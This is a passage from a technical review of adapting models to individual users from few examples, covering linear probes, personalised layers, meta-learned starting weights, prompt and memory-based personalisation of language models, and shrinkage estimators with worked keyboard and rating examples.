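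Their own prototype results are evidence against this explanation. The length of z is the same whichever gesture it is compared with, so the gesture with the highest cosine similarity is also the one with the highest z · (cₖ/‖cₖ‖), which is linear in z. A linear layer with those weights would have made the same choices as the prototypes and scored 0.428 on DB1. The trained layer scored 0.169, so training failed to find this better linear rule. Training made 30 passes over one repetition of each gesture at a low learning rate, and may have stopped too early. Solving the probe's objective fully, as Bensaid and colleagues did, would be a fairer test.

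With text, training only a new output layer is sometimes enough. Marcovitz compared a logistic classifier on the frozen encoder MiniLM with SetFit, which fine-tunes the same encoder, using 20 generated examples for each company policy. The frozen encoder found 91% of the relevant policies with 32% precision, and SetFit found 90% with 31% precision. Replacing the generated examples with messages from customer conversations in the benchmark helped much more than fine-tuning did, raising precision on a separate set of conversations to 40% for the frozen encoder and 37% for SetFit.

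Kang and colleagues got the opposite result with BERT. On the 150 intents of CLINC150, training only the output layer gave 50% accuracy, while full fine-tuning gave 95%. Yet Qu's probe on MiniLM reached 87% on the same dataset with five examples per intent, about a twentieth as many as Kang and colleagues used. Unlike BERT, MiniLM had already been trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. Kang and colleagues also used an unusual output layer, which gave a true-or-false answer for each pairing of a request with an intent's name, and they trained it only on correct pairings.

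Uddin and colleagues found that a frozen model can contain useful information that an ordinary probe misses. With 512 labelled examples and RoBERTa-large, a probe on the last layer averaged 87.2% across 11 datasets, while full fine-tuning averaged 93.2%. They also put each text into 16 fill-in-the-blank templates, such as "[text] It was ___", and trained a probe on the model's activations from 12 layers. This probe reached 92.5% without changing the model.

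Their full method combines many such readings with classifiers computed directly, without gradient training. With 16 examples per class, it averaged 90.0% on the same datasets, compared with 86.2% for LoRA and 84.7% for full fine-tuning. Those datasets had influenced the method's design, but it also beat both alternatives on six others, with 63.8% against about 61%. Fine-tuning through a fill-in-the-blank sentence scored slightly higher, at 90.5% on the original datasets and 65.2% on the other six. The frozen method also runs the model 17 times for every input, and it used another 16 labelled examples per class to choose among classifiers.

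The choice of encoder matters as much for images. With one labelled image per class, Bensaid and colleagues' probe scored 71.1% on features from CLIP, an older image-and-text model, and 87.1% on features from a newer, larger model. Class names alone gave 65.3% and 83.8%, so most of the difference was there before the probe used any images. For Ana's typed or transcribed phrases, a good sentence encoder with a new output layer is therefore a sensible first choice. If the encoder handles her examples badly, changing it is worthwhile.

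### Which layers to change

If part of the encoder has to change, the best part may depend on how users differ. Pillutla, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning with Partial Model Personalization*, tested this with federated learning, in which devices train on their own data and send weight updates, but not the data, to a server. Each device kept one part of the model to itself, while all the devices continued to train the rest together. Average test accuracies were:

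| Task | Shared model | Personal input layer | Personal output layer | Personal adapters | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 23.8% | 24.4% | 25.1% | 24.8% | 25.2% |
| Recognising landmarks | 51.4% | 53.9% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 62.9% |
| Recognising handwriting | 93.2% | 93.6% | 93.6% | 94.1% | 94.1% |

For word prediction, which resembles typing on a phone, the "output layer" was the model's last transformer layer. Personalising that layer gave nearly 90% of the benefit of full fine-tuning while changing 14% of the weights. Pillutla and colleagues' explanation is that people follow the same opening words with different ones, and the model's last layers determine which word it predicts next.

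In speech recognition, users differ in the input. The speakers had different voices and accents but all read standard literary English. Personalising the input layer gave the lowest word error rate, 15.1%, compared with about 15.5% for the output layer, adapters and full fine-tuning.

Adapters did best on landmarks because 23% of an average device's test photos showed places missing from its training photos, which covered only 25 of the 2,028 classes. Full fine-tuning can make a model worse at recognising such places. Adapters leave most of the shared weights unchanged, so the model keeps more of its earlier abilities. Pulling all the weights towards the shared model during fine-tuning, by contrast, raised accuracy by less than a tenth of a point.

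These results are only a rough guide to adapting a model from a few examples. The average device had 88 landmark photos, 298 handwritten characters, 4,964 word-prediction examples or 8.3 minutes of speech, and accuracy still fell on some devices. Ana's assistant would also start with its shared weights already fixed. When Pillutla and colleagues fixed the shared weights before personalising, the output layer lost its advantage in word prediction, scoring 24.93% against 24.96% for the input layer. Adapters still beat full fine-tuning on landmarks, by 63.9% to 62.9%.

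### Starting from better weights

A manufacturer can also make adaptation easier by choosing better starting weights. Ordinary training looks for weights that work well for many people as they are. Gradient-based meta-learning looks for weights that work well after a few training steps on one person's examples. With a single step, it minimises

Σᵤ Lᵤ,test(θ − η ∇Lᵤ,cal(θ))

where θ is the shared starting weights and η is the learning rate. For each training user u, the method takes a step that reduces the loss on that user's calibration examples, Lᵤ,cal. It then measures the loss on the same user's other examples, Lᵤ,test, and adjusts θ to reduce the total across users.

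Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and two users have losses of 0.45θ² and 0.05(θ − 10)². The first user's ideal weight is 0 and the second's is 10. Ordinary training minimises the sum of the losses and settles at 1. If the model is then adapted to each user separately with a learning rate of 1, one step moves the weight 90% of the way to the first user's ideal, but only 10% of the way to the second's. After that step, the two losses total 3.29. Starting from 9 instead gives a total of 0.41, because one step covers most of the distance to the first user's ideal and the weight is already close to the second's. Before adaptation, however, the total loss is 36.5 at a weight of 9, compared with 4.5 at a weight of 1.

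The manufacturer searches for the starting weights once, using many people's data, and each device then needs only a few training steps. The weights are useful only if new users resemble those people and the device adapts roughly as the manufacturer assumed in the search.

*PRISP* (Park, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses a second network to turn a description of the task, such as "Generate a headline for an article", into starting LoRA matrices for a language model. Generating the matrices takes about 0.6 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, although training the second network took two days on four such cards.

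PRISP then adapts the generated matrices to the user. It keeps A fixed and inserts a small matrix C between B and A, so the correction becomes BCA. C starts as the identity matrix, which leaves the correction unchanged, and PRISP trains B and C on the user's examples. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix at rank 8, it trains 8,256 weights, about half as many as ordinary LoRA. Keeping A fixed restricts what the model can learn from a few examples, which should reduce overfitting.

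Park and colleagues tested PRISP on six tasks, using a language model with 0.6 billion parameters and ten past examples from each user. They compared it with prompts containing the user's history, and with a separate LoRA correction for each user that started from 50 examples of the task. Each method's score is the best from several prompt settings. PRISP had the highest average score, 0.378, compared with 0.355 for separate LoRA corrections, 0.332 for the best kind of prompt and 0.297 for the unadapted model.

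The results behind this average varied widely between tasks. PRISP predicted the tag a user had given a film 42.8% of the time, compared with 37.3% for separate LoRA corrections and 8.4% for the unadapted model. Some of the gain over the unadapted model, which did barely better than guessing among the 15 tags, may have come from learning how the task works rather than learning the user's taste, since ten examples can teach both. Training on another user's ten films would show how much of the gain was personal. PRISP correctly chose which of two papers a researcher had cited on 52% of 125 questions, about the rate expected from guessing.

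On two writing tasks, PRISP did worse than the unadapted model when the prompt contained none of the user's history. Its overlap with the wording of users' real paper titles was 0.352, compared with 0.435 for the unadapted model, and for rewritten tweets it was 0.356 compared with 0.441. The generated matrices probably caused most of the drop on titles, because the user's examples allowed only about two training steps, at a learning rate one hundredth of that for film tags. Adding the user's history to the prompt reversed much of the drop.

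Park and colleagues also varied the number of examples per user from 1 to 50. PRISP performed well with few examples and improved steeply as the number grew, while the other methods improved little or not at all. PRISP's starting point may help it learn from additional examples, but generated weights can also make the model worse, as they did on the writing tasks.

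## Personalising a language model through its prompt

A language model that adapts to a user through its prompt produces an answer y with probability

P(y | I, C, x)

where x is the request, I is the developer's instruction and C is the text about the user. Fine-tuning changes the function P, while prompting changes only C.

For Ana's bedtime command, C could hold her five phrases, each followed by the command's name, and x would be "I'm off to bed, lock everything". Ana could read, correct or delete C. But C takes up space in every prompt, and if the model runs on a company's servers, each request sends her data to the company.

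Early results with this method were mixed. *Personalized Large Language Models* (Woźniak, Koptyra and colleagues, 2024) gave models one or two comments that a person had labelled, then asked how the same person would label another. With GPT-4, two examples raised macro-F1 from 24.9 to 30.6 for predicting labels for kinds of hostility but made no difference for emotions. With Mistral 7B, a small open model, two examples raised the hostility score from 18.9 to 23.2 but lowered the emotion score from 22.2 to 20.5.

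Fine-tuning Mistral on everyone's labels, with the person's ID number in each prompt, did much better, scoring 51.7 for hostility and 34.5 for emotions. About half of that gain came from learning the task, since the same training without ID numbers scored 34.3 and 28.4. The fine-tuned model was also trained on far more data, with roughly 2,000 emotion labels per person.

### Retrieved examples and written profiles

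A user with a long history has more examples than a prompt can comfortably hold. With retrieval, the assistant searches the history for the items most similar to each new request and puts only those in the prompt. Alternatively, a model can read the history once and write a short profile of the user, which the assistant includes in every prompt.

*Bounded Personas Match Retrieval on Classification but Not Regression* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026) used LaMP, a standard benchmark, to compare retrieval from a user's past items with a profile of the user. One task was to predict which of 15 categories a user would choose for a news article, and the other was to predict how many stars, from one to five, a user gave in a product review. Each task had 200 users, who typically had about 188 past items each. The retrieval method, BM25, ranks items by the words they share with the request and gives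 rare words more weight. The profile contained a summary of the user's preferences, a few examples and a few rules, such as giving three stars to a product that has a defect but still works.

The table gives the length of the added text in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Rating error is the average distance, in stars, between the prediction and the user's real rating.

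| Text about the user | Tokens per request | News accuracy | Rating error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64.5% | 0.500 |
| Another user's profile | about 250 | 66.5% | 0.565 |
| The user's own profile | about 250 | 74.5% | 0.450 |
| 5 retrieved examples | about 500 | 76.5% | 0.285 |
| 20 retrieved examples | about 2,000 | 79.0% | 0.250 |
| Full history | about 18,800 | 71.5% | 0.280 |

Another user's profile was little or no help, so the benefit came from the right person's history and not just from a longer prompt. On news, the user's own profile did about as well as five retrieved examples. On ratings, it did much worse than the examples, and it still did worse after being rewritten to correct its own errors.

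This is probably because a few rules can describe how someone sorts news, but not exactly how she uses a rating scale. Suppose Ana gives four stars to products with small faults and five only to those she would buy again. A profile that describes her as "a fairly generous reviewer" leaves out this distinction, while two of her old reviews, with their stars, would show it. When Yoon and colleagues removed parts of the profile, news accuracy fell most without the rules, and rating error rose most without the examples.

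It is unclear which model produced these figures. Yoon and colleagues say only that their model has about 7 billion parameters. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (Byrne, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) reports almost identical figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters. The two studies probably share runs, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

### Why more history can make answers worse

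On news, the full history gave lower accuracy than five well-chosen examples, even though it contains everything that retrieval could find. Gu (2026), in *Long Context, Less Focus*, found the same tendency in stronger models. Each model read between 1,000 and 128,000 tokens of background about a user, then chose which of five answers suited that user best. Between the shortest and longest backgrounds, accuracy fell from 79% to 58% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 70% to 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2. Another language model wrote the background and the answers, so real histories might give different figures.

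Gu's explanation concerns attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next step of the calculation. Suppose one token matters and has a score of s, while n irrelevant tokens have a score of 0. Softmax gives the important token a weight of

eˢ / (eˢ + n)

With s = 5, that weight is about 13% among 1,000 irrelevant tokens and 0.1% among 128,000. A real model performs many attention calculations and can give important tokens much higher scores, so the decline isn't inevitable. But the formula shows why filtering the history first can help.

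### Stored memory

An assistant with memory keeps information between conversations, updates it and loads some of it into later prompts. The memory may be a written profile, or a database that the assistant searches.

Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, tested several designs on models from 2026. They started with more than a million anonymised social-media events and used GPT-5.5 to build 200 artificial users, complete with posts, messages, chatbot conversations and calendars. A user's history averaged about 400,000 tokens. GPT-5.5 then worked with the full history, with a memory it had written itself, with Mem0 (a commercial product that stores and retrieves memories), or with Codex, a tool that let it search the original records. Scores are out of 100:

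| | Full history | Written memory | Mem0 | Codex search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per request | 417,200 | 5,300 | 3,600 | 131,600 |
| All tasks | 53.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 | 53.2 |
| Personalised chat answers | 46.6 | 57.7 | 53.7 | 52.0 |
| Tracking changed preferences | 73.1 | 79.7 | 56.9 | 67.9 |
| Finding a vaguely remembered item | 48.8 | 6.2 | 25.7 | 55.6 |

Written memory, at about an eightieth of the full history's length, worked best for general questions and for preferences that had changed. It was nearly useless for finding a particular old post, because the summary left out most individual events. Mem0 kept more of them but did poorly on changed preferences, perhaps because a similarity search can return an old preference as easily as the one that replaced it. An assistant could keep a short written memory and search the original records when a request needs a detail.

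The best design also depends on the model. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, written memory beat the full history overall, by 51.5 to 47.7. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 with a search tool, scored 53.7 overall, leaving nearly half the benchmark unsolved. These results may favour GPT-5.5, which wrote much of the material, and they don't measure whether real people liked the answers. Some tasks also test whether a model wrongly uses its memory when a request doesn't need it.

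### Training a model to infer preferences

Most language models have not been trained specifically to infer a person's taste from a few choices. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) provides this training through a method called few-shot preference optimisation. The training data consist of comparisons, each with a question, two answers and a label showing which answer a particular user prefers.

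At each training step, the method picks one user and puts a few of that user's comparisons, usually four or eight, in the prompt. It then takes another of the user's comparisons and adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. If C is the set of comparisons in the prompt, y₊ the preferred answer and y₋ the other, the method calculates

h = log [π(y₊ | x, C) / π₀(y₊ | x, C)] − log [π(y₋ | x, C) / π₀(y₋ | x, C)]

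and minimises

(h − 1/(2β))²

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is a fixed copy from before this stage. The value h measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer, and β sets a target for that shift, so training does not reward a larger one. This is meta-learning, but the trained model adapts to a new user by reading her comparisons in the prompt, without any change to its weights.

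In an optional step, the model uses the comparisons to write a profile of the user before it answers. Training rewards the model when this profile matches the user's true description.

Those true descriptions exist because the training users are synthetic. Singh and colleagues knew of no suitable large collection of real individuals' preferences, so they used language models to generate more than a million comparisons. For general questions, they created 1,500 personas that varied in age, sex and region. When a persona didn't determine which answer the user would prefer, a model such as GPT-4o chose one at random and added a detail to the persona to explain the choice. This reduced the uncertainty in the labels from 0.64 to 0.13, on a scale where a coin toss scores 0.69. It probably also made the synthetic users more consistent than many real people.

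Singh and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model, and tested it on new synthetic users. GPT-4o, given the user's description, judged whether the trained model's answer suited the user better than the original model's. The FSPO-trained model won 82.6% of the time, or 90.3% with the extra description step. Putting the comparisons in the original model's prompt, without any training, gave a win rate of 63.2%.

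Much of FSPO's advantage didn't come from personalisation, however. A model trained on everyone's comparisons, with no information about the individual, won 72.4%. It achieved about two thirds of FSPO's gain over an even split, similar to the share Kirk and colleagues found with real people. FSPO won 72.1% with four comparisons from the user, no better than the pooled model, and 82.6% with eight. In *P-GenRM* (2026), by contrast, an 8-billion-parameter model that predicts which answer a user will prefer improved from 60% accuracy with one comparison to 73% with three, with no further gain from a fourth.

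Fifty real people also tried FSPO. Each labelled nine comparisons and then chose between pairs of answers to 11 new questions. They preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on varied answers 72% of the time. The study didn't compare FSPO with the pooled preference model, so it doesn't show how much of the preference was due to personalisation.

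A test on PRISM, a dataset of real people's preferences among chatbot answers, gives better evidence that FSPO adapts to individual users. FSPO identified the preferred answer 82.8% of the time, compared with 61.7% for pooled training, though identifying the answer someone prefers is easier than writing one.

Singh and colleagues call their human study preliminary. They chose the questions, removed formatting, and matched the answers for length and number of viewpoints, none of which would happen in ordinary use. They tested only a small model with limited room for text in its prompt, so FSPO might help larger models more or be less necessary for them.

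### A shared instruction that did not learn to adapt

FSPO requires access to the model's weights, which companies often don't give to outside developers. Byrne and colleagues tried to get a similar benefit by improving only the prompt. Their method, MUSE, searches for a single "adaptation prompt", an instruction for turning any user's history into a profile.

The search starts from a hand-written instruction. Qwen3-30B-A3B follows it to write profiles for a few of 40 training users, then uses each profile to predict items held back from that user's history. The model then receives a list of its errors and rewrites the instruction. If the new version does no worse on those users, MUSE scores it on 30 others. Byrne and colleagues tested the instruction that scored best on those 30 on 200 new users for each of the two LaMP tasks.

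The search produced no significant improvement. On news, the final instruction reached 76.5% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for the hand-written one. On ratings, its error was 0.425 stars, compared with 0.400. Putting 20 retrieved examples in the prompt reduced the rating error to 0.250, which was 0.175 stars lower than MUSE's (95% confidence interval 0.095 to 0.260).

To find out why, Byrne and colleagues repeated the search with a wrong-user control, in which they built each training user's profile from someone else's history but still tested it on the original user's choices. When the resulting instruction was given the new users' own histories, it did about as well as the normal one, with 74.0% accuracy on news and an error of 0.425 on ratings. It should have done much worse if the search had been learning how to capture individual habits.

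They also checked the score that MUSE uses to select an instruction. For the 30 users, the news score was 0.833 with their own histories and 0.800 with other people's. The rating score, which rises as the error falls, was 0.896 and 0.883 respectively. Because the score barely changed, it gave the search almost no information about whether a profile suited its owner. The search could still favour better general wording, and most of its edits reorganised the instruction or added generic advice, such as focusing on stable preferences.

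The evidence is too weak to support Byrne and colleagues' conclusion that no search could learn to adapt using this score. The check used only two questions per user, so the news scores amount to 50 and 48 correct answers out of 60. The confidence interval for the effect of using the right history runs from a 5-point loss to a 12-point gain. Among the 200 test users, profiles from their own histories gave 74.5% accuracy, compared with 66.5% for strangers' profiles. The right history does matter, and a score based on more users might have shown this.

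The result therefore counts against this version of MUSE, tested with one model on two tasks that have fixed answers. Retrieval did better, and profiles in general beat having no history, so the result isn't evidence against either. It also leaves open whether a shared instruction could help with writing style or conversation. *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a different approach, PPOpt, which uses each person's interaction history to improve that person's prompts.

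FSPO also differs from MUSE, since it changes the weights and learns from far more data, but it would benefit from the same control. If Singh and colleagues had also shown participants answers based on a stranger's comparisons, they could have measured how much of the 68% depended on the right person's choices. Byrne and colleagues suggest building the control into the search itself by penalising profiles from the wrong user. In its simplest form, the score for an instruction would be

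accuracy with the user's own history − accuracy with a stranger's history

General improvements in wording would tend to raise both terms and cancel out. But an instruction could also raise this score by making strangers' profiles less accurate, so the search would still have to reward accuracy with the user's own history.

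## How the number of examples affects error

Adapting a model to one user always involves choosing how far a few examples should move it away from what works for most people. The right distance depends on how many examples there are, how much one person's examples vary and how much people differ from one another.

### One person's average or everybody's

Suppose a keyboard has to estimate how far Ana's touches usually register below her target. Her individual touches vary around her true average distance, θ, with variance S. Across users, these true averages vary around the population average, μ, with variance T.

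The keyboard could use the mean of n of Ana's touches, x̄. If the touches are independent, the expected squared error is

E[(x̄ − θ)²] = S/n

The keyboard could also ignore her touches and use μ. The squared error is then (μ − θ)², which averages T over all users. A user's own mean is better on average only when S/n is smaller than T, or

n > S/T

The touches must also represent Ana's usual typing. If she makes them all on a bumpy bus, they share an error that averaging can't remove.

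*Model-sharing Games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020) uses the same model to work out when organisations such as hospitals should pool what they learn. In its example, S is 10 and T is 1, so the threshold is ten examples. Three participants with five examples each have an expected error of 2 if they work alone and 1.3 if they all use their joint average. With 25 examples each, the expected error is 0.4 alone and 0.8 with the joint average.

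### Shrinkage

The keyboard can also combine the two estimates, giving weight w to Ana's mean and 1 − w to the population average:

w · x̄ + (1 − w) · μ

Averaged over users, the expected squared error is

w² · S/n + (1 − w)² · T

The first term comes from noise in Ana's touches and the second from pulling her estimate towards other people. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

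w = T/(T + S/n) = n/(n + S/T)

With this weight, the error is ST/(S + nT), which is always lower than both S/n and T. Statisticians call this weighting shrinkage. The population average counts as much as S/T extra examples from the user.

Suppose S is 4 and T is 1, in square millimetres. The expected errors are then:

| Touches | Weight on the user's mean | User's mean | Population average | Shrinkage |
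|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 |

Shrinkage helps most at four touches, where its error is half that of either alternative. By 16 touches, it is little better than the user's own mean.

A company can estimate S and T from its existing users. Users' means vary more than their true averages because each mean contains noise, so the company subtracts the noise variance from the variance of the means. Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, did this for the effects of elementary schools on test scores in one American district. The raw estimates had a standard deviation of 0.121, which fell to 0.109 after the correction. They calculated that shrinkage reduced the average squared error by 24%.

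### The people who lose by it

Now take an unusual user whose true average is 3 millimetres from everybody else's. After one touch, her expected error with shrinkage is

0.2² × 4 + 0.8² × 3² = 5.92

The mean of this user's own touches has an error of 4 after one touch, 1 after four and 0.25 after 16. With shrinkage, the error is 2.5 after four touches and 0.52 after 16, still below the population average's error of 9. Shrinkage protects against noise, but it adds the most error for users far from the average, who most need adaptation.

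Hull and Kolesár derive where this starts to happen. Shrinkage beats a user's own mean only if her true average lies within

√(2 + S/(nT))

standard deviations of the population average. In the keyboard example, that limit is 2.4 millimetres after one touch, 1.7 after four and 1.5 after 16. If users' averages follow a normal distribution, about 1%, 8% and 13% of people fall outside it. More people lose as examples accumulate, although each loses less. Hull and Kolesár accept this when the goal is good results on average. Someone who wanted to limit the worst result for any individual would have to give shrinkage up.

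Users close to the average can also do worse with adaptation than with the shared model. A perfectly average typist has nothing to gain from adaptation, and one touch with a weight of 0.2 adds an expected error of 0.16. The same formula shows that, after one touch, adaptation increases the expected error for everyone within 0.67 millimetres of the average, which is about half of all users under a normal distribution. Their losses are small and other users' gains are larger, so the average error still falls from 1 to 0.8.

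So far, we have assumed that every user's examples are equally noisy. If unusual people are also less consistent, shrinkage pulls hardest on the estimates that should stay far from the average, and can do worse overall than no shrinkage. People with some speech disorders may fit this pattern, because their voices can be both unlike other voices and more variable from one recording to the next. To address this, Hull and Kolesár let the population mean and variance depend on how noisy the estimates are. A speech company could similarly estimate T separately for speakers whose recordings vary a lot.

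### Ratings from 1,394 people

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applied the same weight to people who had rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100 for the PRISM dataset. A shared model scored each answer, and a straight line fitted to each person converted those scores into that person's ratings. The line's height reflects how generously the person rates, and its slope reflects how strongly their ratings follow the model's scores.

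Using one line for everybody gave a typical error of 25.5 points on held-out ratings. Using a separate line for each person reduced this to 23.7, and shrinking each person's line towards the population's reduced it to 23.3. The shrunken line predicted more accurately than the separate line for 77% of people.

Shrinkage mattered more when Raj used fewer ratings per person. Separate lines only matched the population line at 20 ratings, while shrinkage overtook it at five. Raj's variance estimates are about 550 for single ratings (S) and 116 for differences in generosity (T), so estimating only the height of each person's line should break even at about S/T, or close to five ratings. A separate line also needs a slope, which probably explains why it took 20.

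With about three ratings, shrinkage did worse than the population line. The derivation shows that this can't happen on average when S and T are known, so the weights were probably wrong. Three ratings give little information about how noisy a person's line is. Raj recommends using the population line until a person has given five ratings.

Even with all the ratings, shrinkage increased the error for 392 of the 1,394 people, or 28%, compared with the population line. The largest gains and losses were both among people with few ratings. Raj also shows that the method can't improve a choice between two answers, because the answer with the higher score keeps the higher predicted rating as long as the person's line slopes upwards. Accuracy at picking the preferred answer was 68.3% both with and without shrinkage.

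### Shrinking prototypes

Because a prototype is also an average, the same calculation applies to each number in it. Burzer and colleagues use this to adapt activity recognition from motion sensors. For each activity, the device stores the mean μ_D and variance σ_D² of the training users' embeddings. The new user's N examples have mean μ_S and variance σ_S². Her prototype becomes

c = (σ²/σ_D²) · μ_D + (Nσ²/σ_S²) · μ_S, where 1/σ² = 1/σ_D² + N/σ_S²

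The weight on her own mean works out as

N/(N + σ_S²/σ_D²)

This is the shrinkage weight with σ_S² in place of S and σ_D² in place of T. With no examples, the device uses the training users' prototype.

The variance σ_D², which the method substitutes for T, is larger than T because it measures how single examples from all the training users differ, and so includes variation within each person as well as between people. The method therefore gives the user's examples more weight than they have in the derivation. With one example, σ_S² is undefined, and Burzer and colleagues set it equal to σ_D², which makes the weight one half. In the keyboard example, a weight of one half after one touch would give an error of 1.25, which is worse than using the population average.

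On real recordings, one example was nevertheless enough to improve average results. Burzer and colleagues tested each person with an encoder trained on other people, and averaged over 100 random choices of examples. Each example lasted three seconds. The table shows the change in macro-F1, in percentage points, from one example per activity:

| Dataset | People | Activities | Shrunken prototypes | User-only prototypes | Linear probe | Shrunken, partly labelled |
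|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARTH | 22 | 12 | +33.44 | +30.73 | +30.88 | +32.13 |
| HAPT | 30 | 12 | +23.42 | +22.63 | +22.74 | +22.67 |
| WEAR | 24 | 18 | +8.12 | +5.37 | +5.26 | +3.29 |
| HHAR | 9 | 6 | +2.76 | −2.65 | −3.27 | +0.56 |

On HARTH and HAPT, almost any use of the person's data helped a lot, and shrinkage added at most three points. Differences between people in these datasets must be large compared with the noise in a single example. On HHAR, using the person's example alone made the model worse, but using it with shrinkage made the model better. With 16 examples per activity, the methods gave similar results, as the derivation predicts. Burzer and colleagues chose the examples at random from the same recordings as the test data, which makes them more representative than examples from one short session would be. They also report averages, so the model may have become worse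 for some people even where the average improved.

The last column shows a version for partly labelled data, where the user tells the device which activities she performed but not when. The device first subtracts her overall average from her embeddings, which removes any shift that affects all activities alike. It then estimates the probability that each three-second stretch belongs to each activity, based on its distance from the training users' prototypes. A stretch that is 90% likely to be walking counts as nine tenths of a walking example when the device updates the walking prototype. This saves the user from labelling every stretch, but it relies on the original prototypes being roughly right for her. If her walk resembles other people's stair-climbing, her data could move both prototypes in the wrong direction.

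Estimating a variance from a few examples is also risky. Two nearly identical strides would make σ_S² tiny, and the device would then give them almost all the weight. Lin, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?*, avoid this in image recognition by making the weight depend only on the number of examples, with one fixed strength for every device and class. A class with no examples on a device keeps the shared average. On satellite and aerial images, their method's accuracy on the devices' own data was 2.15 points higher than the best competing method's.

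### Better on training data, worse on new data

Retraining a model's weights involves the same trade-off, but no simple formula gives the right amount of change. In Pillutla and colleagues' federated learning experiments on word prediction, personalisation raised every device's accuracy on its training data but lowered some devices' accuracy on test data, a sign of overfitting. Most of the devices that lost accuracy had relatively little training data, but so did many of those that improved most. Results for devices with little data were therefore unpredictable.

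Pillutla and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, which determine the random choices made in training. Personalisation helped some devices with one seed and hurt the same devices with another. The amount of data on a device is therefore not enough to predict whether personalisation will help it. They suggest comparing the personalised and shared models after deployment and keeping the better one for each device, a form of gate.

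Some of the losses may be measurement error. Devices could qualify with only ten test posts, and the model processed at most 20 words of each. With 200 predictions and 25% accuracy, the standard error is about three percentage points, while personalisation raised average accuracy by just over one point. Comparing both models on the same words removes some of this noise, but a small gain could still look like a loss.

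Pillutla and colleagues tried two forms of regularisation, the usual remedy for overfitting. The first was a penalty for moving the weights away from the shared model. At the strength that gave the best average accuracy, the penalty barely changed the results for individual devices. A stronger penalty made the devices more alike but lowered average accuracy. The second was dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The best amount of dropout reduced the number of devices harmed from 256 in 1,000 to 193 and raised average accuracy by 0.18 points. More dropout than that made results worse.

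The keyboard calculation helps to explain why no single strength of pull towards the shared model can suit everybody. A strong pull protects average users from noise but serves unusual users badly, and a weak pull does the opposite. Setting the right strength for each person would require knowing how far that person is from the average, which a few examples can't establish.

Average accuracy hides differences between devices. In *From Classifier Heads to Encoder Prototypes* (2026), one personalised method averaged 87.6% across 11 configurations but only 55.3% on the worst-served device. Two methods that group similar devices had lower worst-device accuracy than a model without personalisation.

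### Why five examples can't choose the settings

A developer has to choose the strength of a penalty, the learning rate and the number of training passes. With plenty of data, the developer can try several values and keep the ones that score best on validation data, which are labelled examples set aside for this purpose. Ana has only five phrases for her command, and any she sets aside can't be used for training.

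Suppose she records five more phrases to compare two settings. One setting would give a model that recognises 80% of her future phrases, and the other would give one that recognises 60%. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the worse model will match or beat the better one on the five phrases 36% of the time. Comparing more settings makes the problem worse, because the setting with the highest score is more likely to have been lucky.

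*The Sample Complexity of Parameter-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) compared 577 candidates for adapting the last layer of CLIP, including the unadapted model. When the validation set had 32 shots or fewer, choosing the candidate with the best validation result gave a worse model than unadapted CLIP. Selection improved on unadapted CLIP when it also took into account how far each candidate's weights had moved from the original.

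Too little validation data can also lead a system to reject useful corrections. *LAMP* (2026) adapts an image classifier by adding corrections from its intermediate layers. On satellite images, with 540 validation images per class, the corrections raised accuracy by 5.3 points with one encoder and 6.7 with another. With only one validation image per class, the selection procedure rejected the corrections in 19 of 20 trials.

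Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, show that cross-validation fails when there are few examples. The method saves data by using every example in turn for training and testing, but a single example per class cannot be split. With five per class, each round trains on four and tests on one, so the score for each class is either 0% or 100%. The best settings for four examples may also not be the best for five. In their tests, settings chosen by cross-validation gave lower accuracy than settings that worked well on average for the dataset, especially with few examples.

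Settings borrowed from other users can also fail, even if they suit most users, because the best settings can depend on which examples a user happened to record. Luo and colleagues found this kind of dependence when they drew ten different one-shot training sets from the same collection of satellite pictures. The best number of training passes ranged from 15 to 40, and the best learning rate for the encoder varied 25-fold. The choice of examples alone could move accuracy from below 50% to above 80%.

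A manufacturer can at least make the penalty depend on the number of examples. For the keyboard, suppose the estimate c minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − c)² + λ(c − μ)²

The solution gives the user's mean a weight of 1/(1 + λ). This equals the shrinkage weight when

λ = (S/T)/n

The penalty should therefore be inversely proportional to the number of examples, and the manufacturer can estimate S/T from other people's data. *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* (2024) uses a similar rule for images, setting the penalty to 1 divided by the number of shots. Accuracy was close to that of a version tuned on validation data, and it depended much less on the learning rate than it did without a penalty.

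Luo and colleagues train several models with different settings and combine their predictions, which avoids having to choose a single setting. In one-shot classification of satellite pictures, nine settings gave average accuracies between 42.5% and 71.0%, and combining models trained with different learning rates and numbers of passes gave 70.7%. On aircraft pictures, the combination scored 63.3%, above the best individual setting's 61.9%. For Ana's five phrases and a linear probe, the extra training would take well under a second. For a large model, each additional setting requires another full training run and another set of weights to store.

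## When the examples do not represent the user's usual behaviour

Shrinkage assumes that a user's examples are a fair sample of her usual behaviour, but often they aren't. Most people record all their examples within a few minutes, so anything unusual about those minutes affects every example.

### Traits, circumstances and slips

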